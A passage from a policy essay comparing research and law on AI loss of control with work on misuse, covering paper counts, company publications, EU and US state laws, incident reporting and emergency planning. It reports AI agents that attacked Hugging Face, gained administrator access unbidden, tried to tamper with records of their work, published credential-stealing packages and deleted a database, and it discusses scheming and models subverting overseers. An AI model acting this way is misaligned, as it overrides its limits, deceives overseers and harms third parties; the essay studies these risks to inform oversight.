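| Loss of control | Control | Limiting the harm a misaligned model could do | 9 |
| Loss of control | Model organisms | Giving a model a known fault in order to study it | 5 |
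| Misuse | Adversarial robustness | Making models resist inputs designed to make them fail | 298 |
| Misuse | Red-teaming | Attacking models to find their weaknesses | 286 |
| Misuse | Safeguards | Blocking harmful requests and answers | 199 |
| Misuse | Biorisk | Studying how AI could help people make biological weapons | 3 |
| Both or neither | Five other subjects | Dangerous-capability tests (55 papers), multi-agent safety, policy, forecasting and AI welfare | 136 |

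### Broad and narrow groupings

Under this broad grouping, 1,406 papers (60%) are about loss of control and 786 (34%) are about misuse. With almost twice as many papers, loss of control is hard to describe as neglected in favor of misuse.

The result reverses if only scheming, control and model organisms count as work on loss of control. These subjects deal most directly with AI systems that might work against the people in charge of them. They account for 48 papers, or 2% of the safety papers and about one in every 1,160 papers at the three conferences. The misuse group is 16 times as large.

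But that comparison defines loss of control strictly and misuse loosely. Biorisk is the only subject named after a particular kind of misuse, and it has three papers. Neither cyberattacks nor self-improvement has its own subject. If both risks are defined strictly, loss of control is ahead again, by 48 papers to 3. The 55 papers on dangerous-capability tests could reverse that lead, because such tests can cover weapons and cyberattacks as well as AI research.

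A fairer comparison would leave out work that companies would pay for even if nobody worried about either risk. Alignment training is the clearest case. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) point out in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that training on human feedback began as a safety technique but also makes models more helpful to users. Interpretability can help developers find ordinary faults, and adversarial robustness has long been part of making any system reliable. Without these three subjects, 488 papers remain for misuse and 292 for loss of control, a ratio of about five to three.

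Even scalable oversight, which accounts for more than half of those 292 papers, has other uses. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper and Mindermann (2026) caution that it is "not uniquely useful for safety", because companies could use it to build systems too capable for people to monitor. They warn of "safetywashing", in which researchers use safety to justify work that has no net safety benefit.

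Research meant to improve a product can also reduce a risk. A model that reliably follows instructions is better for customers and easier to control, and a method for finding ordinary faults inside a model might also reveal a hidden aim. The broad grouping is therefore a reasonable way to estimate how much research could help with loss of control, but it greatly overstates how much attention researchers give the problem itself, since it could include a paper on making a chatbot more polite.

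By contrast, the narrow grouping counts too few papers because it leaves out nearly all research on supervising and monitoring AI. The comparison without the three product-related subjects seems fairest. In that comparison, misuse gets more papers but not many times more, which supports a mild version of the claim that loss of control is neglected.

### A second count with similar results

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) examined 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025, drawn from the same three conferences and seven others, including three on AI ethics. Silva found 2,182 safety papers, whose share of the total rose from 0.5% to 6.4%. Silva's topics are similar enough to group in the same way.

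| Grouping | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Silva's ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control, broad | 1,406 (60%) | 1,346 (62%) |
| Misuse, broad | 786 (34%) | 674 (31%) |
| Loss of control without interpretability and alignment training | 292 (13%) | 187 (9%) |
| Misuse without adversarial robustness | 488 (21%) | 547 (25%) |
| Scheming, control and model organisms | 48 (2%) | 19 (1%) |
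| Biorisk | 3 (0.1%) | 1 (less than 0.1%) |

The broad groupings in the two counts match closely, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks. Both counts include the same three conferences, use DeepSeek models and sort papers into nearly the same four classes. An error in how those models classify abstracts could affect both.

Misuse still leads in both counts on the fairer comparison, but the margin varies more between them, at nearly three to one in Silva's data and five to three in the other count. Part of the difference probably comes from the unclear boundary between adversarial robustness and red-teaming. Silva's model put 127 papers under adversarial robustness and 422 under red-teaming, while the other model divided a similar total almost evenly, so leaving out adversarial robustness removes far fewer papers from Silva's misuse group.

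Silva also tested the labels with a second AI model from another company. The two models' labels matched 98% of the time on whether a paper was about ethics or safety. Agreement was only moderate on whether that concern was central to the paper, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.46. Where the labels differed, a human reader agreed with the original one 96 times out of 131. Errors of this size hardly matter for a group of 1,400 papers, but a few wrong labels could double the count of papers on control or biorisk, or reduce it to zero.

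Silva mainly argues that AI safety has drawn attention away from harms that people already suffer, especially racism against Black people. None of the 2,182 safety papers names a Black community in its abstract. Silva was therefore surprised to find so little research on the dangers most discussed in the field. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, cover control, scheming, dangerous-capability tests or biorisk. This is useful evidence because Silva does not advocate more research on catastrophe and expected the field to be preoccupied with such dangers.

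About 94% of the safety papers rely on automated measurements, while only 1.1% include a study of people and 0.8% use evidence from deployed systems. Automated measurements suit research on model behavior, but relying on them leaves another gap, because passive loss of control depends on what people do. For example, finding out whether reviewers check an agent's code less carefully after six months requires studying the reviewers.

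### Where research on self-improvement might be

The count has no separate subject for self-improvement, but some papers on the risk are probably among the 55 on dangerous-capability tests or the eight on strategy and forecasting. Even if all 63 were about self-improvement, they would be less than 3% of the safety papers.

Other papers may be outside the safety class. A paper that helps AI agents do better research would normally count as work on general capabilities, even if its authors worried about the consequences. The conferences could therefore contain plenty of research on how to achieve self-improvement and very little on how to control it, but neither count can show whether they do.

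Both counts also leave out workshops, where researchers often present newer work. ICML 2026, one of the conferences the counts cover, planned a workshop on AI with recursive self-improvement. The counts also exclude preprints, company reports and blog posts, so they would miss METR's assessment of Anthropic, which contains some of the best evidence on how fast AI research is accelerating.

Those omissions matter most for the AI companies, which publish much of their work themselves. Google DeepMind researchers wrote or co-wrote 107 of the 2,328 safety papers, OpenAI researchers 74 and Anthropic researchers 51. Together, the three companies contributed to at most a tenth of the safety papers.

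### What the companies publish

Delaney and colleagues, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, made an early attempt to fill that gap. They collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They drew partly on the companies' websites, so they included work that never appeared at a conference.

Of the 80 papers, 31 were about better ways to use human feedback and 19 were about interpretability. Ten were about robustness, nine tested models for dangerous capabilities, and two tried to make models forget dangerous knowledge. Only three studied whether AI systems tend to seek power, and one used a model organism. None were about controlling a model that might be misaligned.

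The number of papers the companies published on loss of control also depends on how topics are grouped. If human feedback and interpretability are included, the companies published far more on loss of control than on misuse. Counting only power-seeking, model organisms and control leaves four papers in two and a half years.

Delaney and colleagues also considered how each kind of research might help a company meet regulations or improve its reputation or products. They expected companies to gain little from work on model organisms, safety by design and risks from interacting AI systems, so they thought progress there might depend on outside funding. In the more than two years since that prediction, Anthropic has published work with model organisms, so a company can do such research even when the commercial case is weak.

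A 2026 count tracked the share of safety work at the same three companies over time. It covered 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 publications from Google DeepMind, and used a Gemini model to judge from each title whether the piece was about safety. The share fell at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind.

The count is poor evidence that Anthropic does less safety research than it used to, because it left out the separate website where Anthropic's alignment team publishes much of its work. That work includes studies of models that pretend to share their developers' aims, which are among the most relevant to loss of control. None of the companies publishes most of its research on making language models more capable, so the true share of safety work is unknown. The count also doesn't separate loss of control from misuse, so it can't be used to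 compare them.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) started with 9,439 papers on generative AI by five companies and six American universities, and picked out 1,178 on safety and reliability, published between January 2020 and March 2025. Companies contributed to 383 of these. The companies' work concentrated on alignment and testing, and mostly concerned models before release.

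Again, none of their eight categories is specifically for loss of control or self-improvement. Power-seeking and deception come under alignment, along with ordinary efforts to make models helpful. Malicious use shares a category with privacy. A reader who wanted to compare research on loss of control with research on misuse would have to re-sort the papers.

Strauss and colleagues nevertheless think companies pay too much attention to dangers like loss of control. They argue that worry about human extinction, together with commercial interests, has shifted research towards what a model might do by itself and away from the harm that products do in use. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. On this view, research on deployed systems is neglected whether misuse or loss of control gets more attention.

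That criticism is fair about deployment, but a large alignment category is weak evidence of a preoccupation with extinction, since so much alignment work makes products more useful. Strauss and colleagues also found that companies' public risk disclosures focused almost exclusively on malicious use. At least until early 2025, then, loss of control might have seemed well covered in the companies' research but almost absent from their public warnings.

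### What researchers say is urgent

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, 20 of whom put automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. This matters because a small number of papers might be reasonable if researchers considered a risk remote. The interviews, which Lermen cites, took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Eleven of the researchers worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

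The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that faster AI research would make every other danger arrive sooner. Several researchers called it a risk on top of the others. This complicates the comparison with misuse, because a system that speeds up AI research would also speed up progress towards models that could help someone build a weapon. In 17 interviews, researchers raised the concern that laws, institutions and human understanding would fall behind, and in six, that whoever automated research first could gain a lasting lead.

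Twenty out of 25 is weak evidence about researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and most did not take part. They found seven of the 25 by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, and others through workshops, recommendations and professional contacts. People who already think about self-improvement are more likely to worry about it. But the search also found critics of the idea, and they asked participants to suggest people who disagreed with them, which should have reduced the bias somewhat.

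The academics were more likely than the company researchers to expect major obstacles to automated research. Most people at frontier companies saw a fairly clear path to it. Company researchers said their leaders encouraged them to discuss the subject, while one doctoral student said that anyone who raises it in a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

Each group has reasons for its view. Company researchers see unreleased systems, but their employers benefit when investors expect rapid progress. Academics have watched earlier promises about AI fail, and some also fear for their reputations. Since the interviews, METR's measurements at Anthropic have given considerable support to the company researchers' view. Academics who have not revised their views since 2025 may be underestimating the risk.

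Participants were more divided on what to do. They disagreed about "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from companies or governments. A limit precise enough to enforce, such as a benchmark score, might miss the real danger, while a general limit on "self-improvement" would be hard to measure. Almost all participants favoured more transparency.

The Singapore Consensus divides the research that experts want done into seven policy areas. More than 100 people from 13 countries, including staff of AI companies and government institutes, contributed to it after a meeting in May 2026. One area is loss of control and the oversight of automated AI development. Misuse takes up more of the list, with cyber misuse and biological and chemical security as separate areas.

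Biological weapons and loss of control call for different kinds of research. For biological weapons, the priorities include studying how much a model helps an attacker, improving filters for training data, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Researchers already know how to do most of these things, at least roughly. Casper and Mindermann describe assessing loss of control as "more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science", although tests of abilities such as self-replication are making it more concrete.

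Much of the basic measurement of self-improvement was still missing when the Consensus came out in July. The Consensus asks researchers to find out how plausible and how near an unmanageable intelligence explosion is. It also asks for measures of how AI companies divide their research between people and AI, how often AI systems subvert their overseers, and whether automated safety research keeps up with automated capability research. METR's assessment of Anthropic has since provided some of the missing measurements, but only for that company.

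## What the law requires on loss of control

The EU's code of practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all list loss of control alongside weapons and cyberattacks, so on paper the law treats loss of control and misuse much alike. But most legal duties begin only when a company releases a model, which is often too late to address the risks of self-improvement.

| Law | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Who oversees it | Status |
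|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | "Without undue delay" | The European Commission's AI Office | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services and Attorney General | Signed in September 2025, in force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 |

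### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks and to report serious incidents. A voluntary code explains how to meet these duties. Only the Commission can enforce the Act for these models, and it has indicated that it will focus on whether signatories of the code, including OpenAI, follow it.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) find in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act itself contains relatively little about malicious misuse, while the code requires extensive measures against it. The detailed rules on loss of control are also in the code, so Europe's regulation of both risks depends heavily on a document that companies can decline to sign.

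A signatory must test whether its model can automate AI research, which the code lists as a source of large-scale risk. It may continue to develop or use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. When it puts a model on the market, it must also send the AI Office a report on how it has used the model to develop or oversee other models, and how it plans to improve the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. These rules address self-improvement directly, but each company defines its own levels of risk and decides which are acceptable, so two companies could reach opposite conclusions about the same model without either breaking the code.

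The enforcement powers are recent. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* linked them to a deadline of August 2, 2026. The EU has postponed a different part of the Act, which covers "high-risk" systems in areas such as education and justice, to December 2027 and August 2028.

### California and New York

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risks, including those from its internal use of a model and from a model that evades oversight. It must review these assessments before it releases a model or uses one "extensively" inside the company. Every quarter, it must send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use.

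The law also protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks if they report a danger, and requires companies to give them an anonymous way to do so. According to the Governor of California (2025), the state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties from companies that do not comply.

The RAISE Act is nearly identical, but it requires large developers to register with the state and renew every two years, so New York will at least know which companies the law covers. It also has no equivalent protection for whistleblowers, and it applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York.

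In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) compared these two laws with the EU's rules and a federal bill. They consider the state laws the most explicit attempts to deal with internal deployment, but neither law defines "extensively". A company could measure extent by the number of staff who use a model, the hours it runs or the importance of its work, and get a different answer each time. The state also receives summaries instead of the underlying test results, and has no independent way to check them.

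The threshold of 10^26 operations will become less useful as software improves. In Cunningham and colleagues' data, algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a company could match a model just above the threshold with about 3 × 10^25 operations a year later and 1 × 10^25 the year after that. SB 53 would not cover these newer models, even though they would be just as capable.

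### Federal guidance and a federal bill

US federal guidance has focused on misuse. In January 2025, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a second draft of AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which gives voluntary advice on stopping people from using models to cause harm, for example by making weapons or attacking computers. A developer could follow all of it without considering whether its own model might escape control.

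Federal policy had addressed self-improvement to some extent. Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2025) that President Biden, in his national security memorandum of October 2024, told the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, to test models for several dangerous abilities. One was the ability to automate the development of other dangerous models.

The proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would go much further. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. The Department of Energy would evaluate advanced systems for loss of control and scheming, and developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. The bill's definition of loss of control, as quoted by Stix and colleagues, includes a system that behaves contrary to its instructions or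 operates beyond its intended scope. This definition is even broader than the EU's, and would easily cover the coding agent that deleted a database.

Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, considered federal regulation unlikely because President Trump wants to speed up AI development to compete with China and has described calls for a slowdown as a "conspiracy".

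### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face incident?

OpenAI reported the July incident to the EU's AI Office, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the company may not have had to. The Act defines a serious incident as one involving death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property could plausibly apply, but "property" in this part of the Act seems to mean physical objects.

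The Commission noticed this problem and wrote in its guidelines that serious cybersecurity breaches also count. The guidelines do not bind companies or courts, and they leave some doubt about whether a breach must be an attack on the model or can also be an attack by it. The Institute argues for the broader reading, partly because the guidelines mention models that copy themselves out of secure storage.

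The Act applies most clearly to models on the EU market, and OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the attack. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on July 9 during the incident, also took part. The Institute thinks Sol's involvement probably brought the incident within the Act, and that OpenAI then had to include the research model in its report. If the research model had acted alone, OpenAI might not have had to report the incident.

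In an earlier incident, in May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' login details. OpenAI did not report the incident, and the legal uncertainty may be part of the reason.

California's law would probably have required even less. It has four kinds of reportable incident:

- Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury.
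- Unauthorised access to a model's weights, including theft, also counts only if it causes death or injury.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if it involves 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.
- Deception by a model to undermine its developer's controls counts only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The agents tried to tamper with the records of their work, which might count as deception, but OpenAI would have had to judge for itself whether this made a catastrophe materially more likely. These thresholds are poor at catching early warnings of either risk. If a foreign government stole a model's weights to build weapons, the developer might not have to report the theft until somebody was injured.

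The Institute recommends that developers report certain events whether or not they cause harm, including when a model gets around its developer's controls or carries out a cyberattack on its own. This is a clear improvement, because it is much easier for a company to establish whether an agent left its test environment than to estimate how much the escape raises the risk of a catastrophe. The Institute would also require reasonable efforts to detect incidents, so that a company could not avoid reporting them by not looking.

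### A model that never leaves the company

Suppose a company in San Francisco finishes training a model in January, using more than 10^26 operations. No customer ever uses the model, but the company runs thousands of copies of it to write code, conduct experiments and train a successor.

California's law applies even when a company uses a model only internally. The company's framework has to cover the risks of internal use, and the company must review its assessment before that use becomes extensive, though it decides when that is. It doesn't have to publish a report on the model until it makes the model available to others. The Office of Emergency Services gets a confidential summary every quarter.

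Kwon and Casper point out that a company might adjust its internal model daily and connect it to new tools without any single change seeming important enough to disclose. By the end of a quarter, the company could be using a very different system from the one it assessed at the start.

New York's law would add registration and a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, but only if the company developed or ran the model at least partly in New York. A company that kept the whole project in California could avoid these requirements.

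In the EU, the answer depends on how courts interpret the AI Act. Pistillo sets out arguments on both sides. The Act covers companies that put an AI system into service for their "own use" in the EU, and its definition of an AI system does not distinguish between employees and customers. The Act could therefore apply if staff in the company's Paris office used the model. The Commission's guidelines support this reading by listing use in internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market.

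However, the Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a system goes into service. Kwon and Casper doubt that the scientific exemption would help the company, because it is using the model to build commercial products. They seem right, since otherwise any AI company could call its product development science. But if nobody in the EU uses the model or its output, the Act may not apply to it.

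Even if the Act applies, the AI Office would mainly see the company's general description of its safety procedures. The detailed report is due when a model goes on the market. If the company later sold the successor in Europe, its report might show that AI had done much of the research, but by then the research would be finished.

Under the federal bill, the Department of Energy could demand the model's code and weights. But it would first have to know that the model existed, and outsiders would have no reason to ask about a purely internal model. The bill's main penalty, a ban on deploying a system that breaks the rules, would not apply to such a model either, because the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company.

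NIST's guidance could still be useful if a thief stole the model or an employee misused it, but the guidance would not help the company recognize when its agents were doing more research than people could supervise.

#### Why the law begins at release

Kwon and Casper trace the gap to product-safety law, which assumes that a company first develops a product and then sells it, and that most of the danger comes after the sale. That assumption is reasonable for misuse by customers. Other industries with dangerous development stages have different rules. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at nuclear plants, and drug companies must submit the details of their trials before and during testing.

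One solution is to regulate the company instead of each model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, suggests that duties could begin once a company spends a certain amount each year on AI research or computing power. These duties could cover activities that have little to do with any one model, such as protecting research secrets or watching for sabotage by staff. Such a rule would cover the San Francisco company before it had trained the model, and the company could not avoid it by training a smaller one. But a spending threshold could miss a small company that made an important discovery cheaply.

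### California's next step

The incidents of 2026 changed the politics in California. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. In September 2026, he ordered state agencies to recommend similar rules and to widen the definition of reportable incidents to include more cases of loss of control.

*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the results in November. The recommendations would let the state set minimum safety standards, require independent tests throughout training and development, cap recursive self-improvement, and order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. These measures would close much of the gap before release, at least in California.

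The recommendations are not yet law. Wolffe (2026) reports in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* that four lawmakers have drafted bills based on them, and that Newsom planned an executive order in December so that agencies could start preparing. State senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill on the pace of AI development. The new legislature and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether these bills become law. Becerra supports independent checks and a power to shut models down.

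The proposed cap needs a better definition of self-improvement. The Governor's announcement describes it as a model designing its own successor without human input. A company could avoid a cap based on that description by having one person approve each step, even if that person understood very little of the work. Even Anthropic, which has met its own threshold for automated research, might not fit the description.

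The Institute for Security and Technology has started a programme on this problem. Jackson asks in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* how to tell routine AI development from true self-improvement, and which arrangements of people and AI call for stronger safeguards. The second question is probably more useful for a law because the danger depends on what AI is allowed to change and who can stop it. Regulators can check both without agreeing on when "true" self-improvement begins.

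### Preparing for an emergency

Even good rules could fail, so governments also need a plan for what to do if people start to lose control of an AI. An emergency preparedness report by RAND, a research organisation, defines loss of control as human oversight failing to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with potentially catastrophic results. Emergency services can act on this definition before anyone knows whether misalignment or an ordinary malfunction caused the failure.

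Stix and colleagues want emergency plans that are broad and easy to carry out. They also recommend limiting the harm beforehand in ways that don't depend on predicting how a model will behave. An organisation should first decide whether it is using AI somewhere especially dangerous, such as in critical infrastructure, the military or AI research itself. It should then consider which tools the AI needs and give it only the permissions required for the task. In the San Francisco company, an agent might need to propose changes to the training code but not approve them, or to read test results but not delete them.

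These limits would make an emergency easier to manage, but they hold organisations back when the point of using AI is to work faster than people can. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to push organisations to give AI wider access. They argue that society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which advanced systems have enough access and ability to cause a loss of control once something goes wrong. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't estimate a probability. However, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access in July, which suggests that access can grow even when nobody grants it.

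A power to order a shutdown is useful only if someone notices the problem in time. In July, OpenAI's alarm went off too late for a state order to protect Hugging Face. Reports of near misses would help because they could reveal a weakness shared by several companies before it caused serious harm. The Institute for Law & AI recommends that California collect such reports and confidentially warn other developers with the same weakness. The state may currently share incident reports with other parts of government, but not with those developers.

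Near misses are still a poor guide to a gradual loss of control, which may involve no single incident. To detect one, governments would need regular information about how much research AI does and how well people can check that work.

### Three priorities for governments

Chan and colleagues make this kind of information their first priority. They want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report, in a standard form, how much of their research AI does, how fast AI is progressing and what is slowing it down. Companies would also report how they divide spending among staff, experiments and AI researchers, which would help economists estimate the returns to research effort. They would also report how they decide to widen a model's internal use, who oversees it and what has gone wrong. Independent evaluators could test models before internal deployment or work inside the company,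 as bank examiners do.

The second priority is to be able to slow or direct an intelligence explosion. Governments could make further development conditional on good monitoring, or limit how much capabilities may increase in a given period. They could arrange with data centres to pause particular research jobs, and require some tests to run on computers not connected to other networks. The Hugging Face incident is a good argument for isolating tests in this way. Chan and colleagues also propose tools for checking whether countries and companies keep an agreement to slow down, and support for research on safety and neglected diseases.

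Countries might also come into conflict, because a small lead in AI could become a decisive military advantage. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments share information about incidents, run war games and make clear how they would respond if a rival rapidly expanded automated research.

The third priority is adapting to an explosion that happens anyway. Governments would need emergency plans for loss of control, sudden unemployment and international instability, and may need AI to act quickly enough. They would also need defences against misuse, such as better medical protection from engineered diseases. Chan and colleagues want much of this work to start now because new institutions can take years to build.

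#### Abuse and delay

Governments could abuse the power to slow AI research. Chan and colleagues give the example of a badly designed rule that lets a government hold back every company except a favourite. There is already some reason to worry. In March 2026, the US Defense Department excluded Anthropic from its supply chain after the company refused to let its models be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Institute for Law & AI reports that one federal judge found the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, while an appeals court upheld an exclusion under a different law. The power to stop a company's research would give a government much more leverage in a dispute like this.

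Clear limits would reduce that danger. The same rules could apply to every company above a threshold, and an order to pause could expire unless a court or an independent body renewed it. Leaving the power to pause development entirely with companies also has risks. Chan and colleagues warn that whoever controls the most capable systems during an intelligence explosion could escape the usual checks on power.

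The objection about delay is harder to answer, because an intelligence explosion might bring medical cures years or decades earlier, and a pause would postpone them. Reporting and emergency planning, however, should delay research very little, so they are worth doing even for someone who doubts that an explosion will happen. A cap on automated research could delay it much more. Hospitals and laboratories could keep using existing models during a pause, but they would have to wait for any treatment that only a more capable model could find.

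## Why misuse was taken up first, and whether that order is right

Writers worried about losing control of intelligent machines decades before anyone worried that a chatbot might help someone make a weapon, but practical safeguards addressed misuse first. Anthropic was blocking dangerous questions about biology by May 2025, and Meta's first safety framework, published that year, covered only misuse. Governments are still working out how to define a limit on automated AI research. Some explanations for this order rest on evidence about how companies and researchers behave, while others are plausible guesses.

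### Explanations with evidence behind them

The best-supported explanation for why misuse was taken up first is commercial. No AI company wants its customers to make biological weapons, but the leading companies do want AI to automate their research. *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI as racing to achieve this. According to the summary in *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks companies can steer progress and have so far mostly steered it towards self-improvement.

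A limit on automated research would therefore deprive a company of something it badly wants. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that a developer who slows down for safety bears the competitive disadvantage alone, while society as a whole benefits. Companies also need revenue to recoup their investments. Huxiu's *“AI毁灭人类”警报拉响，OpenAI、Anthropic前研究员离职发声* (2026) reports an estimate that the five largest technology companies are putting more than $1 trillion into AI infrastructure in 2025 and 2026. But these pressures explain weak limits on self-improvement better than they explain a shortage of research on control, because a company that plans to run thousands of AI researchers has a selfish reason to find out whether it can trust them.

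Misuse is also easier to measure, as Carlucci and colleagues' comparison of the records on cyberattacks and loss of control suggests. OpenAI's written rules set binding thresholds only for risks the company considers measurable. But a risk that is hard to measure can stay that way, because without good tests it gets weak rules, and weak rules give companies little reason to pay for better tests.

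Much of the evidence on self-improvement is inside the AI companies. A professor with an ordinary account can check whether a released model will give instructions for making a toxin, but cannot see how much of a company's research its AI agents did last month. Even METR, working inside Anthropic, could publish only part of what it found. This helps explain why academics and legislators started with misuse, but it doesn't explain the companies' own rules, since the companies had the evidence all along.

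Experts also disagree about whether the danger is real. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One answered that people wrongly rule it out as impossible, another that current methods do not lead to general AI. Forecasters in a tournament that Saeri and colleagues cite put the chance of AI causing human extinction this century at roughly 3%. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts it above 10% within ten years, according to Huxiu. This disagreement is better documented than its effect on research. The doctoral student who told Field and colleagues that raising the subject invites ridicule gave direct evidence of such an effect, but this is only one person's account.

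### Explanations that are still conjecture

Misuse may be easier to explain to a legislator because it has a culprit. Police, courts and voters know what to do with a person who builds a weapon, whereas nobody intended the attack on Hugging Face. But this can't fully explain why misuse was taken up first, because governments regulate aircraft and nuclear plants strictly even though most accidents there involve no malice.

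Existing institutions may better explain why misuse was taken up first. International inspectors have checked chemical sites since 1997, and many countries have a cybersecurity agency. An official worried about AI and nerve agents in 2023 could call colleagues who dealt with chemical weapons, but no similar agency dealt with AI systems escaping their developers. But governments can build new institutions quickly when they want to. Britain founded what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, and it has since tested whether AI systems can replicate themselves as well as whether they can help with weapons. The lack of an agency probably delayed work on loss of control but did not prevent it.

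The last guess is that companies took up misuse first because blocking harmful requests helps sell their products. A school or a bank will not buy a chatbot that helps its users commit fraud. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers some support, noting that companies' recent communications show strong concern about immediate harms that affect their brands. The guess explains everyday refusals well, but the biological safeguards less well. Few customers would miss the classifiers that block dangerous biology questions, and those classifiers also get in the way of legitimate biologists, which is why Anthropic has to offer exemptions.

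### Is misuse the nearer danger?

These explanations don't show whether the order was a mistake. People usually defend it by arguing that misuse is nearer and has already hurt people. Saeri and colleagues list deepfake fraud among the harms people suffer daily. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that a House of Lords committee put cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation among the near-term security risks. The committee thought catastrophe less likely but did not rule it out.

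This defence supports a different order from the one companies adopted. Their most developed safeguards are against biological weapons, and Anthropic introduced its safeguards after a trial in which people planned how to obtain such a weapon, not after an attack. If harm already done decided the order, fraud would come first and biological weapons would come later. Loss of control would also have moved up since July, at least under the EU's wording, because AI agents have broken into real companies without anyone telling them to.

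Expert estimates are a better argument for putting misuse first. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks. The experts answered in three rounds and could revise their answers after reading one another's anonymous reasons. For the risks they knew best, they estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2030, meaning more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to society. They first assumed no further measures against AI risks, then assumed pragmatic, cost-effective efforts.

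| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 without further measures | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Weapons and cyberattacks were also the most common choice when all the experts named their three greatest concerns, with 26.8% choosing them. Misuse therefore ranks slightly ahead of misalignment, but the 95% interval for weapons and cyberattacks, 15.1% to 27.5%, includes the estimate for misalignment. "Dangerous capabilities" doesn't fit solely under either misuse or misalignment, because it covers AI systems that can design weapons as well as ones that can do AI research or copy themselves.

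The experts expected pragmatic measures to cut the risk from weapons and cyberattacks by nine percentage points and the risk from misalignment by eight. At equal cost, work on misalignment would prevent more harm if the average misalignment catastrophe were more than an eighth worse than the average misuse catastrophe. The estimates are too rough for that fraction to mean much, and Saeri and colleagues warn that a larger reduction may only reflect a higher initial risk. But the comparison depends heavily on severity, which the study measured poorly at the top of its scale, where a million deaths and human extinction both count as catastrophic. Anyone who thinks that people might never regain control has a strong reason to rank misalignment first, even with these estimates.

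The estimates also cover only the five years to 2030, so they give more weight to whichever danger comes sooner. They predate the Hugging Face incident and METR's measurements at Anthropic.

#### Safeguards that serve both risks

Starting with misuse matters less if the same safeguards also protect against loss of control. Saeri and colleagues argue that measures applied to the model itself, such as alignment training, filters and security for its weights, can reduce many risks at once. The incidents of 2026 partly support this, although the companies had left out the filters that might have prevented them.

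Some of the work on misuse and loss of control does not overlap. Even a perfect classifier for questions about viruses would not show whether AI research is speeding up or whether people still understand it.

Putting misuse first was reasonable while models mostly answered questions, because a person had to act on an answer for it to cause harm. This order became harder to defend once companies gave agents access to company code and networks. By then, work on misuse had produced useful tools, and the companies could have used more of them internally.

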